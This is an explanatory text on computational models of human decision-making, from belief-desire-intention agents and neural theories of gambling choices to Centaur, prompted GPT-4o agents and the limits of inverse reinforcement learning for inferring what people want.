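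Jager acknowledged three difficulties in basing simulations on psychology. Psychologists usually report correlations, but a programmer has to specify a cause for every step. Psychological theories tend to cover events only up to the point when a person acts, while in a simulation the results of an action affect what people do next. And researchers can learn little from an average effect about how much people differ, which can determine whether a new habit spreads.

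A model of littering that Jager built with Rangoni shows what filling these gaps involves. Each agent has a weight between 0 and 100 on behaving properly, and the rest of its motivation goes to doing whatever is easiest. If the agent sees more litter nearby than it tolerates, its weight on behaving properly falls by a fraction R, and if it sees less, the weight rises by the same fraction. Litter therefore leads to more litter. The modellers could set the parameters to reproduce a real field experiment, but they had no data on the size of R, which matters a great deal. An agent that starts with a weight of 60 and makes five visits to a dirty street ends with 35 if R is 10%, and with 10 if R is 30%.

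The model also treats the sight of litter as changing what the agent wants, an assumption the field experiment may not settle. A real person might care about proper behaviour as much as before but have concluded from the litter that people in this street don't mind it. If a notice explained that a lorry had spilled its load that morning, this person would go back to using the bin, but the simulated agent would not, because it has no belief for the notice to change.

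### Beliefs, desires and intentions in a loop

One way to guarantee that agents have beliefs is to program them in. The belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI, draws on Dennett and on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions matter as well as beliefs and desires. An intention here is a plan that the agent has committed itself to carrying out. The programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each labelled with the goal it serves and the circumstances in which it applies. The agent then repeats a cycle, which Adam and Gaudou set out in six steps. For a simulated Mina who has gone to the cupboard for biscuits, it would run as follows:

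1. Perceive: she sees an empty packet.
2. Update beliefs: she no longer believes that there are biscuits in the cupboard.
3. Revise intentions: she drops the plan of taking biscuits from the cupboard, because it can't succeed. She keeps the goal of getting a biscuit.
4. Filter plans: the library has two other plans for getting biscuits, asking a colleague and walking to the shop. She believes that the shop is open and that a colleague is at his desk, so both apply.
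5. Select a plan: she decides to ask the colleague.
6. Act: she takes the first step of the plan, which is to walk to his desk.

A simulated person who commits to a plan has less to calculate. If Mina maximised expected utility at every moment, she would reconsider the whole afternoon each time she passed a bowl of apples. The BDI version of Mina keeps heading for the colleague's desk until she learns something that makes the plan pointless or impossible.

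This agent easily meets Bennett's unity condition, but the architecture doesn't specify how she should choose between plans. Some programs select the plan with the highest expected utility, while others take the first one on the list that applies. The researcher Emma Norling objected that people do neither. She proposed that agents decide as experts often do, by studying the situation carefully and then acting almost automatically.

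Adam and Gaudou give several reasons for using BDI agents. The agents can have different mistaken beliefs, as when each person fleeing an earthquake has a different mental map of the blocked roads. They can reason about each other's beliefs. They can also explain an action by reporting the goal and belief behind it, which is useful in a simulator that trains people to negotiate or manage a crisis. And since people tend to describe their decisions in terms of goals and beliefs, a modeller can put what farmers or pilots say in interviews almost directly into the program.

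Realism also has considerable drawbacks. Statistics on people's ages and incomes are easy to find, but records of what they believed at the time are not, so some modellers have put volunteers in virtual reality and watched what they did. The agents also need a lot of computing power. When researchers put BDI characters into the game *Unreal Tournament*, performance suffered as the number of characters grew. The standard architecture doesn't include learning. Adam and Gaudou warn that unless the agents can explain themselves, a BDI simulation becomes almost impossible to understand, even for the people who wrote it. They rate the architecture highly for training but consider it less useful for proving or discovering something about society, where simple models are easier to interpret.

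Clean tests of whether BDI changes what a simulation produces are hard to find. Novák and colleagues came close with teams of military surveillance robots. They first used a simple planner that reacted to events, found it too inflexible, and replaced it with BDI agents. The BDI agents coped better but were so demanding that Novák and colleagues recommended them only for tasks that need complex deliberation. Sun and Naveh gave more realistic minds, though not BDI ones, to the agents in an older simulation of survival in groups. They also added institutions that punish agents for not sharing food, so a change in who survives could come from the institutions instead of the minds. To isolate the effect of psychology, a modeller would have to run the same simulated world twice and change only the agents.

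### Learning a theory from ten thousand gambles

A BDI modeller has to write the psychology by hand, but other researchers have tried to learn it from data. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems, when the largest earlier set had fewer than 300. They trained neural networks to predict how many people would choose each gamble.

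Some of the networks had to follow a theory. In neural expected utility, people compare the gambles' expected utilities and choose by the logit rule, but the network can learn any utility function, u. Neural prospect theory also learns how much weight people give to each probability. At the other extreme, an unconstrained network took in all the numbers describing both gambles and could combine them in any way to make a prediction.

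| Model | What it can learn | How often it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | The utility of money | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | The utility of money and the weights on probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | When to use each of two utility functions and two sets of weights | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything | 84.81% |

The utility function that the first network learned looked much like the ones economists had proposed. Each extra dollar added less utility than the one before, and the function treated losses differently from gains. The largest improvement came from letting people's view of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer.

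The mixture of theories was an attempt to keep that improvement in a form people can read. One of its utility functions treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses extra weight. One set of weights leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how these functions and weights are blended. If one gamble is better in every respect, the model skips this calculation and uses a fixed probability that people will choose it. The mixture kept about three-quarters of the unconstrained network's gain over prospect theory.

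The value of this freedom depends on the amount of data. With only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, theories designed by people tended to outperform the networks. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists may have kept their theories simple because they had too little data to support complicated ones. The project's first report, *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), had tried to work around the shortage by training a network first on the predictions of an existing psychological model and then on real choices.

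In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) asked whether the networks had learned about people in general or about people who answer surveys online. They compared Peterson and colleagues' data, which came from participants recruited online, with data on 150 similar problems from laboratories at two Israeli universities. The table gives the average squared error in the predicted share of choices, multiplied by 100.

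| Network trained on | Error on new laboratory problems | Error on new online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Laboratory choices, with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Each network did well on its own kind of data and badly on the other. The online network also did badly on a larger collection of laboratory choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky et al., 2019) describes this collection as 694,500 decisions by 926 people.

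The difference was greatest where one gamble was clearly better. For example, a 60% chance of $10 is better than a 50% chance of $10 whatever someone's attitude to risk. In most such problems, people chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time in the laboratory and 62% to 97% of the time online. Thomas and colleagues could account for more than half of the gap by supposing that 27.6% of the online participants guessed and that the rest were less consistent than people in the laboratory. For those who didn't guess, their formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 0.62, which in the logit rule is the same as lowering the precision by 38%. If 95% of people in the laboratory choose the better gamble, this gives 86% for the online participants who aren't guessing and 76% for all online participants.

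Peterson and colleagues had repeated their main findings with new participants and 1,000 new problems. That makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't rule out Thomas and colleagues' criticism if the new participants were just as careless. The criticism also applies to what the networks learned. Peterson and colleagues found that gambles with a clearly better option were among those where the unconstrained network most improved on a simple theory. The fixed probability in their mixture may therefore partly measure how many people weren't paying attention. Including it would make a simulation more realistic for an online survey but less realistic for a decision like choosing a pension.

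### Centaur

A model of gambling doesn't describe how people learn, plan or remember. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all of these with a single model called Centaur. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including everything the 60,092 participants saw and the 10.7 million choices they made. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it. The training left the original model's numbers unchanged and adjusted only an added set 0.15% as large.

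Error here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what the person did. An average error of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
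| A choice among three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

With new people in familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Part of its advantage may come from using each person's earlier choices to predict the next one. Its predictions can therefore adjust to someone who is cautious or careless, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. In the slot-machine test, the specialised model was trained only on a game with two machines, whereas Centaur was also trained on games with more than three. Neither difference explains why Centaur did better than the original Llama, which was given the same text.

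Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well, but dispute whether that makes it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and the same method could fit any data, even data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises concerns about treating a model's success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it resembles a human mind.

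Binz and colleagues report two results that bear on these objections. In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, so it doesn't predict everything equally well. This is a weak reply to *Not Even Wrong*, because a Centaur trained on artificial players might well have predicted them instead. The brain scans are more relevant. Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity during one of the tasks better than Llama's did, although Centaur's training had used no brain data. But as with neurons that seem to represent value, a correlation doesn't show what the activity represents. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of the mind as the next step, so they and their critics may disagree less than the titles suggest.

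### Looking for a desire

In neural expected utility, the desire is easy to locate in the function u, which gives the value of each sum of money. It is harder to locate in the mixture of theories. Suppose someone offers Mina a coin toss that wins her $10 or loses her $8. The toss is worth $1 on average under the utility function that treats gains and losses alike, and −$3 if the other function counts losses double. The model blends the two functions in proportions that depend on both the toss and the alternative to it, so the same toss can be attractive next to one alternative and unattractive next to another. The blend depended mostly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how widely the payoffs varied. A modeller could read this as a desire to avoid losses, which grows stronger when more is at stake, or as a mistake people make in certain kinds of problem.

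No part of the unconstrained network has to represent a desire. A model that gives each gamble one fixed value and uses the logit rule must make consistent predictions across choices. For example, if it predicts odds of 3 to 1 for choosing A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, it must predict 6 to 1 for A over C. The unconstrained network can predict any odds for the last pair, and can even predict that most people prefer C to A. Without the consistency constraint, it gained less than one percentage point over the mixture of theories. We can't learn much about beliefs from any of these models, because the problems generally stated the probabilities.

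Centaur has about 70 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody assigned any of them to a belief or a desire. Binz and colleagues hope to find out what its internal activity represents. In the meantime, researchers can study its behavior, as they study people's. In one of the tasks, a player repeatedly chooses between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other ship's, and the player may find treasure on arrival. Suppose a ship flies to the other ship's planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who acts from habit will choose the same ship again, while one who plans will choose the other ship, because it usually flies to that planet.

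Planning, unlike habit, requires a belief about where the ships go. When Centaur played the game by itself, some of its runs looked like pure habit, some like pure planning and others like a mixture, as is true of people. A further test would be to add to the instructions that the ships have swapped routes. If Centaur then predicted that players who plan would switch ships immediately, it would be fair to say those simulated players have a belief about the ships, wherever in the network that belief might be. If Centaur instead needed many more rounds to adjust, its planning would be a good imitation of choices it had seen, without a belief about where the ships go.

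### Readable models from unreadable ones

An accurate model that nobody can understand may still help people write one that they can understand. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment where people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product good or bad. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They turned this suggestion into a formula, which fitted better than any of the three strategies the original researchers had considered. The formula scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5, so the formula clearly left some of the pattern in people's choices unexplained.

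They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of these, people had taken the product with fewer good ratings, but with one from a more reliable expert. So Binz and colleagues replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average. Suppose that the most reliable expert likes product A, while only the two least reliable experts like product B. Counting gives A one point and B two. Their formula for trusting the best expert gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.375. For someone who puts 30% of the weight on counting, the totals are

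A: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1

B: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.375 = 0.86

and this person chooses A. If the second-best expert also liked B, its total would rise to 1.51 and the person would choose B.

The new formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. Binz and colleagues designed it after looking at these people's choices, so it still needs a test on other people. But it is an encouraging example of layering in Edmonds's sense, because they used Centaur to work out where to look and the final model runs without it. A reader can also interpret parts of the formula, such as the weights on the experts, which work like beliefs about who can be trusted. If a manufacturer turned out to have bribed the best expert, a modeller would know which weight to change, whereas Centaur has no number that plays this role.

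*OptScientist* (2026) describes a system that automates more of this work by searching for readable formulas in data, including the choices between gambles that Plonsky and colleagues described. The system first uses theories of decision-making to propose quantities that might matter, such as the average payoff of each gamble, and then searches through combinations of them. One combination it selected was the difference between what a person received and what they might have received, which resembles the missed payoffs in Camerer and Ho's learning rule. But a readable formula may not describe beliefs and desires, so somebody still has to judge whether a term like this one represents regret, learning or just a useful pattern.

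### Language models with instructions

A modeller can also tell an ordinary language model what sort of person to be. The instructions are then an intentional description in plain English. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to test which instructions make simulated people more like real ones.

In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each gets what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20. Someone who expects that will ask for 19 to get the bonus, someone who expects 19 will ask for 18, and so on. When Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein ran the game with 108 students, about three-quarters asked for 17, 18 or 19. GPT-4o with no special instructions asked for 19 in 87% of its games.

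Manning and Horton wrote ten sets of instructions, most of which told the model how many steps ahead to think, and looked for the mixture that best matched the students. In that mixture, 47% of the agents were told to think one to three steps ahead and 34% were told to vary between zero and five. Most of the rest picked low numbers at random or took the safest option. For comparison, they tried instructions with no theory behind them. One set told the model to be a historical figure, another gave it a personality type from a popular test, and a third told each agent which number to choose.

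They measured the mismatch between simulated and real choices with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Instructions | Mismatch in the original game | In two variants of the game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.93 and 0.95 |
| Steps of reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 and 0.28 |
| Historical figures | 2.16 | Worse than no instructions |
| Personality types | 2.36 | Worse than no instructions |
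| A fixed number for each agent | 0 | Worse than no instructions |

Biographical detail made the agents more lifelike in a sense, but it had little to do with how people play this game. The best mixture of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar. Agents that other researchers had earlier given realistic ages, incomes and other traits still mostly asked for 19. The agents with fixed numbers matched the students perfectly but were useless once the rules changed. Agents given instructions about how to reason did better because the same instructions lead to different numbers in different games.

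For a much harder test, Manning and Horton varied the rules to define 883,320 games. Both players could earn the bonus in some games, but only one could in others. They drew 1,500 games at random and collected usable answers from 4,249 people, about three for each game. They had fixed the agents' instructions months earlier. The table compares the probabilities that the agents and each rival assigned to people's actual choices.

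| Rival prediction | Average advantage of the agents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 times |

The last row shows that cognitive hierarchy was not a strong benchmark here. The agents beat it by a factor of 1.48 but beat pure guessing by a factor of only 1.22, so guessing beat cognitive hierarchy by a factor of about 1.2. Manning and Horton used the plain version of the theory, without the logit error that improved it so much in Fudenberg and colleagues' tests. They also took its average level of reasoning from earlier research, whereas the agents' instructions had been tuned to the students' choices. They added this comparison after registering their plans, in response to suggestions. Their result is good evidence that the instructions improved GPT-4o, but weaker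 evidence that language models predict strangers' play better than a well-fitted theory would.

These agents are easy to apply to a new game because anyone can describe the rules in words, whereas most theories need a mathematician to work out what they imply for each game. However, much of the model stays hidden. A modeller can read the instruction to think two steps ahead but not the calculation that follows it, and the same words might produce different behaviour in a different language model. In version A of Mina's game against the stranger, a modeller could use a quantal cognitive hierarchy to calculate exactly how sure she was that the stranger would go left. A modeller who used GPT-4o would have to ask it, then check whether the answer agreed with its choice.

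Manning and Horton simulated a population using agents that were not copies of particular people. A simulation can describe a population accurately even if it is wrong about every member. If half the people in Mina's office always take biscuits and the other half always take apples, a model in which everyone chooses by coin toss will predict the daily totals well, but it won't identify who would mind if the biscuits disappeared.

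Some evidence suggests that added detail can also help with individuals. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture of theories to fit each participant, its average squared error on that person's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory. That is a modest gain for a much more complicated model. Binz and colleagues want to add facts such as age, personality and income to Centaur's data so that it can capture how people differ. These facts might narrow down what Mina wants, but many people of her age and income don't care for biscuits. A simulation of her in particular would also need a record of her choices and some idea of what she believed when she made them.

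## What goes wrong when a machine infers what people want from a model with too little or too much detail?

A machine that shops for Mina could copy her past choices, but to do better than she does, it has to work out what she wanted. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, a method for doing this. The machine starts with a policy, which is a full record of what a person does in each situation. It assumes a planner, the process that turns the person's wants into behaviour. It then searches for a reward function that would make this planner produce this policy. A reward function is the counterpart of a utility function in models of sequential decisions.

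Mina's walk to the cupboard can illustrate the method if we work backwards from her choices. Suppose the machine already knows that an apple straight away is worth 7 to her and an apple after a wasted trip 5, and it sees her go to the cupboard 73% of the time. If it assumes the logit rule with a precision of 1, the cupboard must be worth 1 more than the apple, or 8. If it also assumes that she is 60% confident of finding biscuits, the value of a biscuit, b, has to satisfy

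0.6 × b + 0.4 × 5 = 8

so b is 10. If the machine instead assumed that she was 90% confident, it would put b at 8.3. If it kept the 60% but assumed a precision of 2, it would put b at 9.2. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases.

When one decision leads to another, the machine also has to count what comes later:

value of an action = reward now + γ × expected value of the situation it leads to

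The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step away counts compared with a reward now. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that economists independently developed mathematics very similar to that of inverse reinforcement learning, including the logit rule. Economists use it to predict the effects of untried policies. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past sales are little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. Researchers therefore estimated what car owners want and used those estimates to calculate how they would behave under other taxes. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of drew on 110 million Google Maps trips. It estimated how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved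 the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

A reward function can improve a machine's performance without accurately describing what anyone wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is acceptable if the machine only has to imitate someone, but not if the purpose is to find out what that person wants. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version of finding out what people want, which is to learn a utility function so good that an AI maximising it could make the world better for people than they could themselves. Its author adds in the essay's discussion that this requires a good model of people's mistakes.

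### Mistakes read as wishes

Many human errors are systematic, but most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do what is best for them, apart from random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates people walking through a small town to find lunch and studies what happens when a machine ignores systematic errors.

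Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Suppose the doughnuts give her a reward of 10 when she arrives and −8 one step later, when she feels unwell, while the café gives her 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. In total, the café is worth 8 to her and the doughnuts 2. But Alice discounts the future hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + d) of its full value.

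| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the doughnuts and 5 from the café | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 2/6 + 6/7 = 1.2 |
| At the doughnut shop, 2 steps from the café | 10/1 − 8/2 = 6.0 | 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.2 |

Alice doesn't foresee the change, so she takes the shorter route past the shop and is tempted. Beth, another simulated person, has similar preferences but foresees the change, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour adds one step, the café is still worth 2/7 + 6/8 = 1.04 to her at the start, more than the 0.9 she would get by giving in.

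Suppose a machine records someone eating doughnuts on two days and walking the long way round to the café on a third. If it counts the choices and applies the logit rule with a precision of 1, it will conclude that doughnuts are worth about 0.7 more to this person than the café, and it will have to treat the detour as a random error. More days in the same proportions only make it more confident. The evidence favours a preference of 0.7 for doughnuts over a preference of 0.7 for the café by 2 to 1 after three days and by 1,024 to 1 after 30.

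When Evans and colleagues gave the machine a planner that allowed for temptation, it inferred a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, although the person had chosen doughnuts at two of the three lunches. They showed the same lunches to 50 people, and 54% agreed that the person preferred the café, but this is weak support because the margin of error was 7 points. A separate experiment with 120 people gives better support. After seeing the simulated person choose the café twice, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's or Beth's.

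People who had no such background, and did not know whether the person had accurate beliefs, more often suggested other explanations. For example, Alice might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. Temptation is therefore only one of the details a planner may need, and a machine would make new mistakes if it always assumed temptation.

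Other omissions lead a machine to mistake a person's limitation for a preference. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person can look only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a small reward nearby and never see a large one further away. A machine that assumes they saw both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. At worst, a wrong assumption about the available options leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

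The machine's records may also be incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a doctor's decision can look poor because the data omit something the doctor knew. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decision look optimal. This helps researchers see where information might be missing, though some decisions really are poor.

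A person's irrationality is often a smaller problem for inference than a model that leaves it out. In the experiments in *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming ordinary logit choice harmed inference far more than any differences between the biases did. A bias can even improve inference when the model includes it. Beth's detour on the way to the café shows both that she prefers it to the doughnuts and that the doughnuts tempt her, while walking straight there would have shown only the preference.

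### How accurate does the planner have to be?

Since nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, the method is useful only if a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that someone who knows the observed choices can construct a planner very close to the assumed one that still leads to an enormous error in the inferred reward. But this planner has to differ from the assumed one at exactly the observed actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

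Under further assumptions, they proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

so the possible error shrinks in proportion as the model of the person improves. The constant c is positive if choices respond smoothly to rewards. One consequence is that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must never switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. That sounds safe, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates their condition.

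Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on people, using a game in which a player lands a spacecraft on a pad and the machine has to infer where the pad is. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A machine that assumed they were skilled pilots would misread where they were trying to go. The machine's estimate improved steadily as the researchers made the assumed pilot more like the real ones. However, they did this by mixing in a program trained to imitate the same ten people. A psychologist who adds biases to a model one at a time has no such guarantee of moving it closer to the truth.

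Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They measured the difference between two reward functions by how differently they rank possible policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all the usual planners, they proved that an error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a difference of 0.5 or more, meaning the two reward functions have almost nothing in common. Small errors about the effects of actions can lead to the same result.

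Suppose one reward function for Mina gives the kitchen no special value. A second is identical except that she gains 990 whenever she walks into the kitchen and loses 1,000 when she walks out a minute later. If a reward one minute away counts for 99% as much as a reward now, the later loss counts as 990 when she enters and cancels the gain. A machine that assumes 99% therefore can't tell the two reward functions apart by watching her. But if the correct figure is 98%, the later loss counts as only 980, so someone with the second reward function would gain 10 from every visit and keep walking in and out of the kitchen. Larger sums could make this gain arbitrarily large, even if the assumed and correct percentages were almost equal.

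The two teams' results seem to contradict each other, since Hong and colleagues proved that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect. The difference lies mostly in what the machine has to learn. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, it had to estimate a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and their proofs assume that enough is known for only one answer to fit the data best. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including strange ones that reward Mina for entering a kitchen. They accept that ruling out such functions in advance might avoid some of their results, but anyone who does so must be sure not to rule out the true one. A roughly correct planner may therefore be good enough for a machine that already knows what sorts of things people want, but not for one that starts with no idea.

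An error in precision is much less serious. Skalse and Abate report that it only rescales the rewards, so it never changes how the inferred reward function ranks policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains the same result in another setting. It also shows that the error in what the machine learns is limited if the person's behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one.

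This reassurance holds only if the precision is the same in every situation. Suppose that Mina chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time when she is rushed, with a precision of 0.5, and pears over plums 88% of the time when she is relaxed, with a precision of 2. Tea is then worth 2 more to her than coffee, and pears are worth 1 more than plums. A machine that assumes a precision of 1 throughout will infer differences of 1 for the drinks and 2 for the fruit, and wrongly conclude that her preference for pears over plums is the stronger one.

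Developers who train language models on human feedback face this problem. People compare pairs of answers, and a program infers a reward function from their choices, usually assuming that every choice reflects their preferences with the same precision. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower precision for comparisons in which a bias has probably distorted people's judgement. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) varies the precision by what people were attending to. If Mina shows a robot how to carry coffee while thinking only about spills, her route past a laptop reveals little about how much she cares about the laptop. The robot can then ask for another demonstration in which she attends to it. Both proposals add a detail about the person but still use a reward function to describe what the person wants.

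Even with a perfectly accurate planner, a machine may not be able to infer what a person wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount as Alice does, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out which policy would be best for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that when a person is still learning what to do, a machine can recover only their favourite action in each situation, unless it makes stronger assumptions. If Mina always ends up with biscuits, the machine can't tell whether she would rather have apples or crisps when the biscuits run out. Beliefs are also hard to recover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concludes that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world.

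### Leaving the planner open

A machine with no built-in planner could try to learn both the planner and the reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two, even if the machine knows the person's whole policy and so can predict what the person will do in any situation.

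Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are. So however much of someone's behaviour the machine observes, it cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone.

Suppose Sam, who works in Mina's office, always takes an apple, whatever else is in the kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate readings that would fit this behavior.

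| Reading of Sam | Reward for an apple | Reward for any other snack | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Take an apple, whatever the rewards are |
| Perfectly greedy | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three readings predict that Sam will take an apple every time. But a machine built to please Sam would have no reason to buy any snack under the first, would buy apples under the second, and would buy anything except apples under the third.

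The greedy reading looks sensible here only because the example is small. Applied to Sam's whole life, it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Sam does in each situation, including leaving an umbrella on the train and sending an email to the wrong person. By that standard, Sam never makes a mistake, so a machine can't help Sam do better.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about how badly a machine can do when it doesn't know a person's reward function. The machine's regret is how far its policy falls short of the best one for that reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. The person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so the machine can't rule this one out.

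### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One measure of something's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A machine could therefore look for the planner and reward function that together have the shortest program.

Suppose the shortest program for Sam's full policy is a million bits long. Any program for a planner and reward function that fit Sam can be turned into a program for the policy by adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 50 bits, the program for the planner and reward function can't be much shorter than 999,950 bits, because otherwise adding the instruction would give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits.

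The degenerate readings almost reach this limit. The indifferent reading is the policy's program plus a short instruction to ignore rewards. The greedy reading is the same program plus an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a short search for the highest reward. The perverse reading is the greedy one with two minus signs added. Each is therefore only slightly longer than a million bits, and a sensible account of what Sam wants can't be much shorter.

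Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged when the original account is sensible. Suppose that account says Sam pursues health and friendship, with a few human biases. The reversed account says Sam hates health and friendship and reliably fails to avoid them. Both accounts produce the same behaviour, and the reversed one is a barely longer program.

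Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is probably longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what Sam will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and people change their minds about what is rational. An account of Sam's wants would therefore contain information about whoever drew it up, as well as about Sam's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer their claim about length as a conjecture and say their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. If it is wrong, a sensible account might be about as short as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still wouldn't clearly favour it.

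A small difference in length between two theories, such as 20 bits, depends on the programming language they are written in. Some languages might make it easier to write a planner that maximises rewards, and others one that minimises costs. Under a common rule, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a difference of 20 bits makes one theory about a million times more probable than the other. The machine's conclusion about whether Sam likes apples would then depend on which programming language was used.

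Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three readings in the table, but a machine could still satisfy this rule by treating Sam as indifferent in some situations and perfectly greedy in the rest.

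### How far the result reaches

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no amount of observation could supply. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody wants and when somebody has made a mistake.

The four working tests for attributing beliefs and desires would rule out the degenerate readings of Sam. The indifferent reading contains no desires, and the perverse one fails because Sam's actions don't make sense given what Sam supposedly wants. The greedy reading needs a new reward for every situation, so no desire explains choices across situations. But the tests are assumptions about what a good description looks like, and they don't come from Sam's behaviour. Using them is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that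 the machine needs such assumptions.

Inference is harder when several interpretations fit a person's behaviour. When Evans and colleagues inferred that someone who mostly ate doughnuts preferred the café, they treated the person's undiscounted utilities as the real preference and the pull of immediate reward as present bias. A modeller could instead treat that pull as a desire, and observing more lunches would not settle which interpretation was right.

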